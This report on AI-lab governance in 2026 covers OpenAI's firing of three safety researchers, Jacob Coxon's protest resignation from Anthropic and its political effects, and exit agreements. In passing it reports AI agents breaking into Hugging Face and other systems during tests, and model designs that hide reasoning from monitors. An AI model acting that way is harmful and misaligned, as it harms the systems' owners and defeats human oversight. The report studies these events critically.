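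All three also spoke in public. Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can keep up, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition calling for it. On 10 September, Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes both posts.

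### The leak inquiry

The *Wall Street Journal* later described the summer's events in a report that also appeared in the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Staff at several AI companies were discussing designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal asking companies to avoid these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with two dozen members, including Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

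Korbak was also dealing with Greenblatt on a different matter, as OpenAI's contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the agents' logs. The outside team worked from OpenAI's offices for six days, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. OpenAI's staff disagreed about how much the team should see. Glaese, who ran research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from the team, while Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) made a similar complaint to OpenAI on 9 September, citing a *New York Times* report that the company had dictated the terms. Korbak wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages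 after a set time.

On 1 September *The Information* reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", but said he was worried about starting a race towards models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. Its security team called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages for those chats. Greenblatt denies giving the publication any confidential information.

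By then two of the three researchers had been in contact with the same outsider. Balesni had discussed model designs with him or her, and Korbak had discussed the break-in. OpenAI could reasonably ask about these conversations, although the researchers had a legitimate reason to have them.

About a week after the phone checks, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October, the day the news broke. OpenAI confirmed that day that it had parted with three people but did not name them. Nolan says Bloomberg reported that some of the information at issue concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. That could mean the design of the models or the computer systems that run them. The difference matters because METR's investigators needed to know something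 about the systems.

### The letter and the replies

A week later, the three published their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied being the source for *The Information*'s article and said it had undermined their attempt to agree on limits between companies. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside auditors and to avoid changes that make models harder to monitor. They also wanted written rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups.

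OpenAI replied on 9 October in a note from its research leaders, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) gives in full. The leaders referred to a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They wrote that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, that it forgives mistakes made in good faith, and that it would soon sign contracts with outside assessors. Two days earlier, a research leader had written in a memo to staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

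On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this was a fireable offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and set a deadline of 13 November. According to his office, Congressman Greg Casar, who led the letter, had already complained in a follow-up to an earlier letter that OpenAI was unwilling to provide information. As far as is known, OpenAI has not published an answer to the October letter, and none of the three researchers has brought a legal claim.

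### The two accounts compared

| Question | OpenAI | The researchers | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| What information did they share? | Sensitive information, which it has not described | Nothing confidential | Disputed, and the content is undisclosed |
| With whom? | Partly an outside evaluation group, but the breaches went further | METR and Greenblatt, within the mandates of their jobs | Both sides accept that they talked to outsiders, but dispute whether they followed the rules |
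| Did executives and directors know? | No public answer | Balesni's managers, some executives and some board members knew of his work on monitorability | Undisclosed who approved which exchanges |
| What written reasons did OpenAI give them? | It has not claimed to have given any | None | Apparently agreed |
| Did the use of Signal matter? | It was not an approved app, but was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are a normal security precaution | Agreed that Korbak used Signal with Greenblatt, disputed how much it mattered |
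| What did Wang do wrong? | The access to an executive's email was not itself the problem | She opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | Undisclosed what OpenAI objected to |

OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's inbox so that she could help with recruiting. Financial Express quotes her as saying that she asked the IT department to remove the access, that nobody did, and that her phone mixed the executive's messages with her own. She says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening the executive's email. A spokeswoman later told the *Journal* that the company had no problem with the access itself. Both statements could be accurate if OpenAI believes she did something improper with what she read, but she says she did not share the email's contents. The open letter also mentions a rumour inside OpenAI about a shared "board-level memo" and says that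 nobody had raised this with the three researchers. The alleged sharing may be part of the further breach that OpenAI alludes to, but the company has not said so.

Explaining his dismissal, Korbak first wrote in October that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR. He later told the *Journal* that it had objected to his use of "unsanctioned channels" with a third party. The two accounts are compatible, since Greenblatt was working for METR at the time. They suggest that OpenAI objected at least partly to the channel he used. Using an unsanctioned channel is less serious than leaking and easier to prove.

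OpenAI, however, told NPR, the American public radio network, that all three had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to an NPR report carried by KJZZ. It later alleged a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. If the allegation is true, the open letter leaves out the most important facts. But the three could not easily rebut a false allegation either, because they do not know which acts OpenAI means.

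It seems unlikely that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers simply as a reprisal for public criticism. The inquiry began with a damaging article, and there is no report that OpenAI dismissed the hundreds of other employees who signed the petition. But OpenAI has never publicly accused the three of being the article's source, so the offence it dismissed them for does not seem to be the one it set out to investigate. Investigators looking for a leak may find smaller breaches, and managers then decide how severely to treat them. The best test of OpenAI's motives would be how it treated other employees who had used Signal with outsiders or opened an email not meant for them. If it only warned those employees, the researchers' suspicion would look much stronger.

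Balesni has allowed for a less sinister explanation. He wrote that part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

### The case for confidentiality

OpenAI has a stronger case for strict rules than it made in its brief statements. The design of a leading model may be worth billions of dollars, and someone can leak it to a rival or a foreign government in a single message. Another company that wanted to test its models for safety would also have reason to protect such information. In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff almost as much access as an employee has, but it excluded model architectures because of the high risk of leaks.

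The researchers' own views also support a safety argument for secrecy. They feared that companies would race to build models nobody could monitor, and that race could start if rivals learned from a leaked article that such a design makes models more powerful. An employee who cares about monitorability should therefore want architectural details to stay secret, and the three say they had no reason to leak them.

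Disappearing messages make enforcement harder because a company that suspects secrets have reached an outsider can't see what its employees sent, and so can't establish whether any of them leaked the secrets. OpenAI was also answering questions from Congress about METR's investigation, so it had another reason to want the messages kept. An employer can reasonably expect its staff to discuss confidential work on systems it has approved, where it can keep the records, even though Korbak is right that many people in the technology industry delete messages as a precaution against theft.

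Outside evaluation may depend on such rules, because a company will show evaluators more if it can trust its staff to keep to the agreed limits. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, said that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety groups and that there probably should not be one, but added that this did not make the dismissals right.

OpenAI also has reasons to keep quiet about individuals. A detailed accusation might expose the company to a lawsuit, reveal part of the secret it is trying to protect or make it harder for the three researchers to find work.

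These arguments justify having and enforcing rules, but they do not show that the rules were clear in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI had never before let outsiders investigate an incident like this. The research leaders call the policies "clear", while the open letter says the company was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. OpenAI could largely settle this by publishing the rules that were in force in August, without discussing anyone's conduct.

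### Did the dismissals silence other staff?

The three researchers claim that their dismissal has had a chilling effect, with colleagues now avoiding useful and permitted conduct for fear of punishment. This could happen even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the researchers, because colleagues can respond only to what they know about the dismissal.

When an employer publishes the reason for a dismissal, other employees can compare their own conduct with it. Somebody who learns that a colleague was dismissed for selling a secret to a competitor has no reason to stop talking to METR. Without a published reason, employees look for what the dismissed people had in common. Korbak, Balesni and Wang criticised the company publicly, worked on safety and dealt with outsiders, and two of them helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. A cautious colleague may decide to avoid all of these activities.

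Staff will probably stop sharing minor observations with outside evaluators before they stop reporting serious problems. Suppose an engineer used to think that talking to an evaluator carried a one in 10,000 risk of losing her job, and now thinks the risk is one in 200. She would probably still report agents attacking another company, but she might not mention a slightly odd log entry, because the likely benefit is too small. Yet OpenAI's early signs of trouble in May and June were similarly minor, and nobody knew at the time how much they mattered.

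OpenAI could gather good evidence of a chilling effect by counting the concerns that staff reported internally before and after October, or by asking staff in an anonymous survey what they would be willing to tell an evaluator. A fall in reports would not be enough by itself, because OpenAI also paused some of its work and tightened its monitoring that autumn, and both could have left fewer problems to report. Comparing safety staff with engineers who rarely deal with outsiders would help separate these explanations. Evaluators could also record how often employees refuse to speak to them or ask for a manager to be present.

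The public evidence is much thinner. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is well placed to hear this, but he is also a party to the dispute, and people who are angry about the dismissals are more likely to contact him. Wang wrote on X that people inside OpenAI were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three, but this is a different complaint and is little evidence of whether colleagues now keep quiet. thezvi observes that nobody at OpenAI had commented on the dismissals, although several former employees had condemned them. Current staff could be silent out of fear, but few people in any company discuss a colleague's dismissal in public.

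The three researchers had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but in November it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. The researchers regard the terms as a retreat from what Altman had promised. Wang still worries that employees will be too afraid to tell the assessors what is really happening at the company. That is a serious problem for any evaluator who relies on interviews, and a contract with OpenAI cannot solve it.

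Even when fear doesn't keep employees from speaking up, their warnings can make little difference. According to the House letter, which relied on the *New York Times*, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the break-in that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

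thezvi argues that OpenAI cannot undo the damage by saying that it supports open debate, because it would say this whether or not it were true. It would have to do something costly or hard to fake. Clear written permission for employees to talk to outside safety groups would be a good start, since OpenAI could not easily dismiss someone who had relied on it.

### Earlier disputed exits

In a similar dispute in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov of its Superalignment team for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says the supposed leak was a harmless brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers. After a security incident, he had also sent the board a memo he had written on the need to protect OpenAI's models and technical secrets from foreign espionage.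 He claims the personnel department gave him a formal warning for this, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*.

The main difference is that Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly which act he was fired for. Outsiders could then discuss whether the act deserved dismissal, and many concluded it did not. thezvi suggests that this may have influenced the company in 2026. Giving a specific reason had made OpenAI look worse, so its managers had an incentive to give less detail the next time.

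Aschenbrenner's case also suggests that a chilling effect need not last. According to the 2026 letter, OpenAI staff could disagree openly and were encouraged to consult outside experts until that year's dismissals. If his dismissal frightened people in 2024, many of them had recovered within two years.

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's AI ethics team. In late 2020, managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She set conditions for staying, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. In February 2021, Google dismissed Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had reportedly used a script to search her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. As in the OpenAI case, the company cited a rule about information, while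 Mitchell believed the real cause was her criticism.

Outsiders could judge part of Gebru's case because the disputed paper came out in 2021. More than 2,000 Google employees also signed a public protest over her exit. Nothing comparable followed at OpenAI in October 2026. Its staff may have been more afraid than Google's, or they may have known something about the dismissals that outsiders did not.

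## Do public resignations change what companies and lawmakers do?

An employee who thinks a company is acting dangerously can stay and object, or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He focused on how they affect each other, and part of his analysis is discouraging for anyone who hopes resignations will reform an organisation.

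### Exit and voice

One of Hirschman's examples was the Nigerian railway, which served its customers badly even though lorries competed with it. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained the loudest, were the first to switch to lorries. The managers therefore lost their most useful critics, and they felt little financial pressure to improve because the state covered the railway's losses.

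AI developers may have a similar problem. Good safety researchers can find another job quickly, often at a rival, so those most worried about their employer can leave easily. If Leike, Schulman and Vallone argued hardest in meetings at OpenAI, its managers heard fewer arguments after they moved to Anthropic. But managers have more reason to listen to someone they would be sorry to lose, and Hirschman thought the possibility of exit gives voice much of its force.

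He also considered people who cannot escape an organisation's effects by leaving it. Parents who move their child out of a poor state school still live in a town where that school educates most of the children. Somebody who believes AI could kill everyone is in a similar position, because quitting would not protect them. They therefore have a reason to stay and argue, or to resign publicly and keep arguing from outside, as Robinson did with his essay.

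Officials who resign from government rarely protest in public. *Resignation in Protest* (1975), by Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck, compares senior American officials who resigned during much of the twentieth century with British ministers. The great majority of the Americans left quietly, and those who protested in public seldom held such senior office again. British ministers risked less by protesting because they kept their seats in Parliament and could return to government later. The comparison is better evidence of why officials keep quiet than of whether protest changes policy, since nobody knows what a government would have done if the official had stayed.

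### What giving up shares can show

Employees of AI developers come to own their shares over time, under a vesting schedule, and lose any unvested shares if they leave early. A warning from someone who accepts that loss is more credible.

Suppose a developer has 100 researchers, of whom 20 privately believe that its work could end in catastrophe. If researchers lost nothing by resigning with a public warning, perhaps 10 of those 20 would do it. So might 8 of the other 80, because they wanted attention or were starting a rival company. The chance that any one warning was sincere would be 10 in 18, or about 56%. Now suppose that leaving means giving up shares worth several years' pay, and that only 4 of the 20 and 1 of the 80 would still resign with a warning. The chance that a warning is sincere rises to 4 in 5, or 80%.

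The cost helps because it deters insincere people more than sincere ones. But in this example it also keeps 16 of the 20 believers quiet, so a lack of protest resignations is poor evidence that staff are content. The calculation also doesn't show whether the 20 are right, since people can give up a lot of money for a mistaken belief.

How much a person sacrifices by giving up shares when they resign depends on their other wealth and job prospects. The loss is small if a rival company replaces the shares, and someone who is already rich can bear it more easily than a colleague with a mortgage.

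### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, worked for three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He worked first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he joined in May 2026 because he thought it was more open about safety, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* He told his managers at Anthropic about his concerns and considered moving to a safety role, but decided that even safety work would make him "complicit in the race". In Hirschman's terms, he chose exit from OpenAI, then a few months of voice at Anthropic, then exit again. He was not one of Anthropic's safety staff, so his resignation did not reduce the number of people working on oversight and could have an effect only through what he said in public.

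He announced his resignation on X on 8 September. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that builds its own successors and becomes far more capable than people. He said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives express more fear in private than in the press. He thought many OpenAI staff had not understood the stakes, while Anthropic's staff had, but felt they must win the race because no rival would behave as responsibly.

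Coxon's claims were narrower than the headlines suggested. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake. He feared that Anthropic would have to skip steps in future but, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), said he had not seen it compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors. That is a large concession, because readers of his post could easily assume he had witnessed specific misconduct.

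Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He may have given up a lot of money, since Anthropic listed on the stock market in November and most of his former colleagues became multimillionaires, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). But he still had shares in OpenAI, which may have made it easier to give up the others. At a Stanford event on 9 November, he called his OpenAI shares "blood money" and, when asked why he kept them, said he liked money. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that he changed his mind within days and promised their whole value to AI safety organisations. The shares are a reason to think his sacrifice was smaller than it first appeared, but they are weak evidence that he exaggerated, since he was attacking OpenAI as well.

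His post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million for Leike's resignation post in 2024 and about 1 million for Sharma's in its first 48 hours. View counts don't measure how many people saw a post, although ABC7's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) states that the posts reached more than 100 million people. Even so, the audience was far larger than those of earlier leavers with more senior jobs.

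Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) treats this support as the main difference between Coxon's resignation and earlier ones.

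Joe Benton had already left Anthropic when he called Coxon's description "broadly accurate", though some accounts count him as a third serving colleague. He explained his departure in a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *'We may not survive this'*. He had managed the company's Scalable Oversight team, so his departure is a more relevant loss for oversight than Coxon's. Hardly anyone outside the company had noticed it until he decided, two weeks later, that it was a good moment to explain it. Coxon's post may have encouraged him to speak, an effect that a count of bills would miss.

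Hubinger's statement is better evidence than Coxon's in one respect. As head of alignment science at Anthropic, he was in a position to know whether the company had a plan for aligning superintelligence, whereas nobody can observe the probability of extinction. He still worked there and had no obvious reason to embarrass the company.

Anthropic declined to comment on the posts, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. In a risk assessment published in August, it had judged the danger of its models causing catastrophic harm through automated research to be low, but was less confident of this than before. This is partly consistent with Hubinger's view. He said in a follow-up post that current models pose a low risk, and that he was worried about what they might build.

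### Coxon before the New York City Council

Coxon's only known testimony to lawmakers was at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had invited him while promoting a package of AI bills. He told the council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, according to Dugan in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, gave similar warnings remotely.

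One of the council's proposals was a "kill switch" for rogue AI systems. According to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*, Coxon thought it might help for a while but that only slower development would be enough. He also said nobody yet knows how to control any AI system. This is hard to reconcile with Hubinger's view that today's models pose little risk, unless "control" means a guarantee that a model will never do something its developer forbids.

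Perhaps the more useful result of the hearing was that company representatives had to answer questions in public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send people after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. When Menin asked how large the worst risks were, Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development, said she did not know and that a 1% chance of catastrophe would be as unacceptable as 20%. Asked about the three researchers OpenAI had just dismissed, she said she had not been involved and that the company had strong policies against retaliation. These answers contained little new information, but they are on the record and councillors can refer back to them.

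### What was already under way

Many political events closely followed Coxon's post, but the timing doesn't show that the post caused them all. The table lists the main events in order.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Relation to Coxon's resignation |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the Hugging Face break-in | Earlier |
| Late July | Two members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Earlier |
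| July | Staff of AI companies publish the "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Earlier |
| August | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training and tests | Earlier |
| 8 September | Coxon announces his resignation | |
| 9 September | California's governor signs AI bills | Legislators had passed them before he resigned |
| 9 September | OpenAI calls for mandatory national rules | Later by a day, probably in preparation before |
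| 9 to 11 September | Dozens of members of Congress call for action | Later, and many cite him |
| 12 September | Amodei calls on the industry to slow down | Later, but he already wanted government vetting |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar unveil a bill to ban superintelligence | Later, but work had probably started before |
| 25 September | New York City's council prepares AI bills | Later, with an unknown starting date |
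| 5 October | Coxon testifies in New York | A direct result |

The California bills are the clearest case of coincidence. Coxon might conceivably have made a veto more awkward, but he had no part in writing the bills or getting them through the legislature. OpenAI's call for national rules came so soon after his post that its staff had probably begun working on it before he posted.

Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, appeared four days after the post, and Coxon's criticism of Anthropic may have affected its timing or tone. But *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that Amodei was already calling for mandatory government vetting of AI models when Coxon left. The essay's title also echoes the July letter. In *AISN #81*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe the influence on public opinion as cumulative, with the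 chief executives' calls for a slowdown adding to the attention Coxon had drawn.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill within three days of the post and unveiled it on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and the Republican senator Ted Cruz had each already been working on AI legislation, according to IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). A bill creating a Cabinet department would be difficult to write from scratch in two weeks. Coxon may have helped the bill get attention, but Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes it as unlikely to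 pass in a Congress that Republicans control.

The best evidence of his influence is what members of Congress said that week. Cruz said he had read the whole thread and found it highly concerning. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI, and Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a select committee. But Cruz also recalled Elon Musk telling him a year earlier that the odds of AI destroying humanity were 10 to 20%, so he had already heard a comparable estimate from someone much more famous. The difference in September was that millions of people were discussing it at once.

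The speeches did not lead to new laws. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that the House would sit for only four more days before the November elections and that its Republican leaders showed no urgency. The Speaker planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won a majority, and one senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. The government told CBS News that its AI Security Institute would continue to test advanced models (*Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*).

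Coxon's influence is easiest to trace in New York City, because Menin asked him to testify for her bills. Gioino (2026) reported on the bills in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*, 17 days after Coxon's post. It isn't clear when the council's staff began drafting them, and there is no sign that the council had voted on them by early December.

### The summer's incidents as a rival cause

The security incidents of July and August could explain much of this even without Coxon. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) dates the AI Kill Switch Act to days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Its sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, want developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. Coxon's post came after the break-in, and Lieu jokingly called it "exhibit number 739" for passing the bill. Anthropic also disclosed that summer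 that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests.

Comparing Coxon with Sharma helps separate the effect of resignations from that of incidents. Sharma's work on safeguards was closer to the dangers than Coxon's, and his warning was grave. But he left before the incidents, and no bill is known to have followed. In July the incidents led to a bill within days, without any protest resignation. In September a resignation came after the incidents, and lawmakers responded to it almost at once. This suggests that incidents can prompt legislation on their own, and that a public resignation may achieve little without them.

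The comparison is only suggestive, because Sharma wrote about several crises at once, while Coxon bluntly accused two companies. Sharma also had no senior colleague publicly confirming what he had written. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, suggests that the break-in and the year's advances in AI had made people more receptive than they were to earlier warnings. On this view Coxon was partly lucky, since many people had given the same warning before him.

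Data centres had also made AI companies unpopular for reasons unrelated to extinction. Lichtenberg cites polling in which 64% of respondents thought it was not good to build data centres rapidly and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Several pollsters date the turn in public opinion to February and March 2026. Voters who already blamed AI companies for their electricity bills may have been more willing to believe a former employee who called the companies reckless, and politicians facing an election in November had a reason to care what those voters thought.

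### The staff who stayed

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July is the main example of AI company employees speaking out collectively. By one count, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed it, and later reports give more than 1,300. The signatories included co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist and senior researchers at Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development deliberately, so that governments and companies could slow down if necessary.

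The request was modest, which probably helps explain why so many people could sign. A researcher who wants an immediate halt and an executive who wants to keep building for now can both support developing better ways to slow or stop AI development. Company leaders also signed, which made the letter harder to dismiss as the complaint of a discontented minority. But the letter is a poor test of whether managers listen to dissent, because some managers signed it and its request was addressed to the government.

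Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to the growing staff concern that led to the letter. But the companies were also investigating break-ins by their own models, which would have been a strong reason to pause even without the letter. OpenAI then started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August, so any delay the letter caused there was short.

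The letter had a clearer influence on the terms of the debate. By 23 September, Altman and Amodei were telling the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down and wanted governments to agree on global safety rules. The signatories had asked the US government for something close to that two months earlier. But on 22 September, President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that he wanted no part of international AI regulation, which was a serious setback for a request addressed to his government.

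Individual employees have gone further than the letter without resigning. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's safety systems group, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the Sanders bill, which could close down much of their employers' current work. Lin, an Anthropic researcher who develops safeguards that monitor the company's chatbot, Claude, said AI companies should slow development to a quarter of its current pace, according to Business Today's *Anthropic researcher calls for AI slowdown*. Unlike Coxon, these employees can still see what happens inside their companies. They are also taking a risk, as the three researchers OpenAI dismissed believe their own case shows.

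NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that Coxon said at Stanford he was not convinced he was having more impact than if he had stayed to do safety research, and that he did not rule out returning to an AI company. He also claimed that leading developers pay "lip service" to slowing down only to prevent a mass exodus of staff. He meant this as a criticism, but if he is right, the threat of exit has already changed what executives say, and 1,300 people who might leave have more leverage than one who has left. Whether they could also change what executives do would depend on how many were prepared to leave.

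### Objections to the warnings

In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that extinction forecasts lack a validated model or method, unlike almost every other forecast governments use. People tend to assume that a figure such as 10% was calculated, when it may be a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a state should be able to justify burdensome restrictions to citizens who do not share the forecaster's intuitions.

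This is a good objection to treating Hubinger's 10% as a measurement. Similar figures from other people do little to answer it, since many people can share a guess. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. But lawmakers do not need an exact probability to ask why a company is building something that its own head of alignment science does not know how to make safe. Some of Coxon's predictions can also be tested fairly soon, such as his statement that highly dangerous AI systems could exist by the end of 2027.

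People who leave may also have a rival company or a campaign to promote. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, suggested that some of the messages from Anthropic's staff could be publicity before the company's share listing, since saying that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. That motive is unlikely for Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic shares before the listing. It is harder to rule out for colleagues who stayed, but announcing that the company has no plan for its most serious problem would be unlikely to attract investors. If the warnings were instead meant to frighten investors, they did not stop Anthropic from raising $81 billion in November, in the largest share offering ever.

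A more damaging criticism is that publicity can take the place of evidence. Ian Krietzberg, an AI correspondent at Puck News, told Fortune (2026) that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed no private information or specific wrongdoing. Lichtenberg connects the episode with what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 115 million views are no reason to believe Coxon more than Sharma, whose audience was about a hundredth the size.

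The attention a public resignation draws can help people obtain evidence. Benton used it to ask for things outsiders could check. He wanted AI companies to disclose their progress towards AI that improves itself, along with their safety incidents and near-misses, and he wanted independent confirmation that they meet minimum safety standards. A legislator who doubts every forecast of extinction could still support those demands. It is also unfair to expect everyone who leaves to bring documents, because revealing a company's secrets may lead to a lawsuit, and a general warning may be the most a cautious person can safely give.

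## What may a departing employee say?

Employees of AI developers usually sign a confidentiality agreement when they join, and it continues to apply after they leave. Some companies also ask departing employees to sign a second contract in return for severance pay or, at OpenAI until 2024, for keeping shares they had already earned. Outsiders therefore need to know what a former employee signed to interpret that person's silence.

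### The usual terms

A confidentiality agreement forbids a person to reveal non-public information learned at work. It often has no end date, so the duty lasts until the information becomes public. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it is true and based entirely on published material. A former researcher who writes that the tests in a public system card were too easy would probably breach a non-disparagement agreement, even though she revealed nothing confidential. Telling a friend about an unpublished test result, without comment, would breach only a confidentiality agreement.

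A company can use shares to put pressure on departing employees. Coxon lost only unvested shares when he left Anthropic. Threatening to take back vested shares goes further, and a California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called it "egregious and unusual". A company can also restrict sales. Shares in a private company have no open market, so holders mostly have to wait until the company arranges a sale. Someone excluded from every sale may be unable to turn valuable shares into money until the company lists on a stock exchange.

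A non-compete clause bars a leaver from working for a rival for a set period. California treats such clauses as void for employees, wherever they signed them, so Leike could move from OpenAI to Anthropic without a break. English courts will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and is no wider than reasonably necessary. According to press reports in April 2025, some Google DeepMind staff in Britain had non-competes of six months, and some senior researchers had a year, on pay. These clauses don't forbid criticism, but a safety researcher who spends a year away from the field may return with out-of-date knowledge. One who is still formally employed that year also owes the company an employee's loyalty. The British government proposed a three-month limit in 2023 but did not legislate for it at the time.

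### OpenAI's exit agreement

From 2019, OpenAI sent departing employees who held units, its form of shares, a letter saying they had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep those that had vested. Hasnain quotes the sentence from *Vox*, which obtained the papers. BW People's *OpenAI Ends Non-Disparagement Clause For Employees* reports that some staff came under pressure to sign within a week.

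The release required signers never to disparage OpenAI and to keep its terms secret "now and forever". It also made them liable for all damages a breach might cause the company. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post that reprints the main clauses, points out that a critical blog post could in principle have cost its author more than they owned. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing their vested shares or being unable to sell them. The secrecy clause made these terms hard to discover, because signers could not explain their silence. After William Saunders resigned from the Superalignment team in February 2024, someone asked him why, and he answered "no comment".

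Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left that April. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, a review of that spring's departures, he was prepared to lose shares that made up 85% of his family's net worth. By refusing, he kept the right to criticise OpenAI in public, but his employee confidentiality agreement still applied. He could say that he had lost confidence in the company, but could not reveal confidential information to support this.

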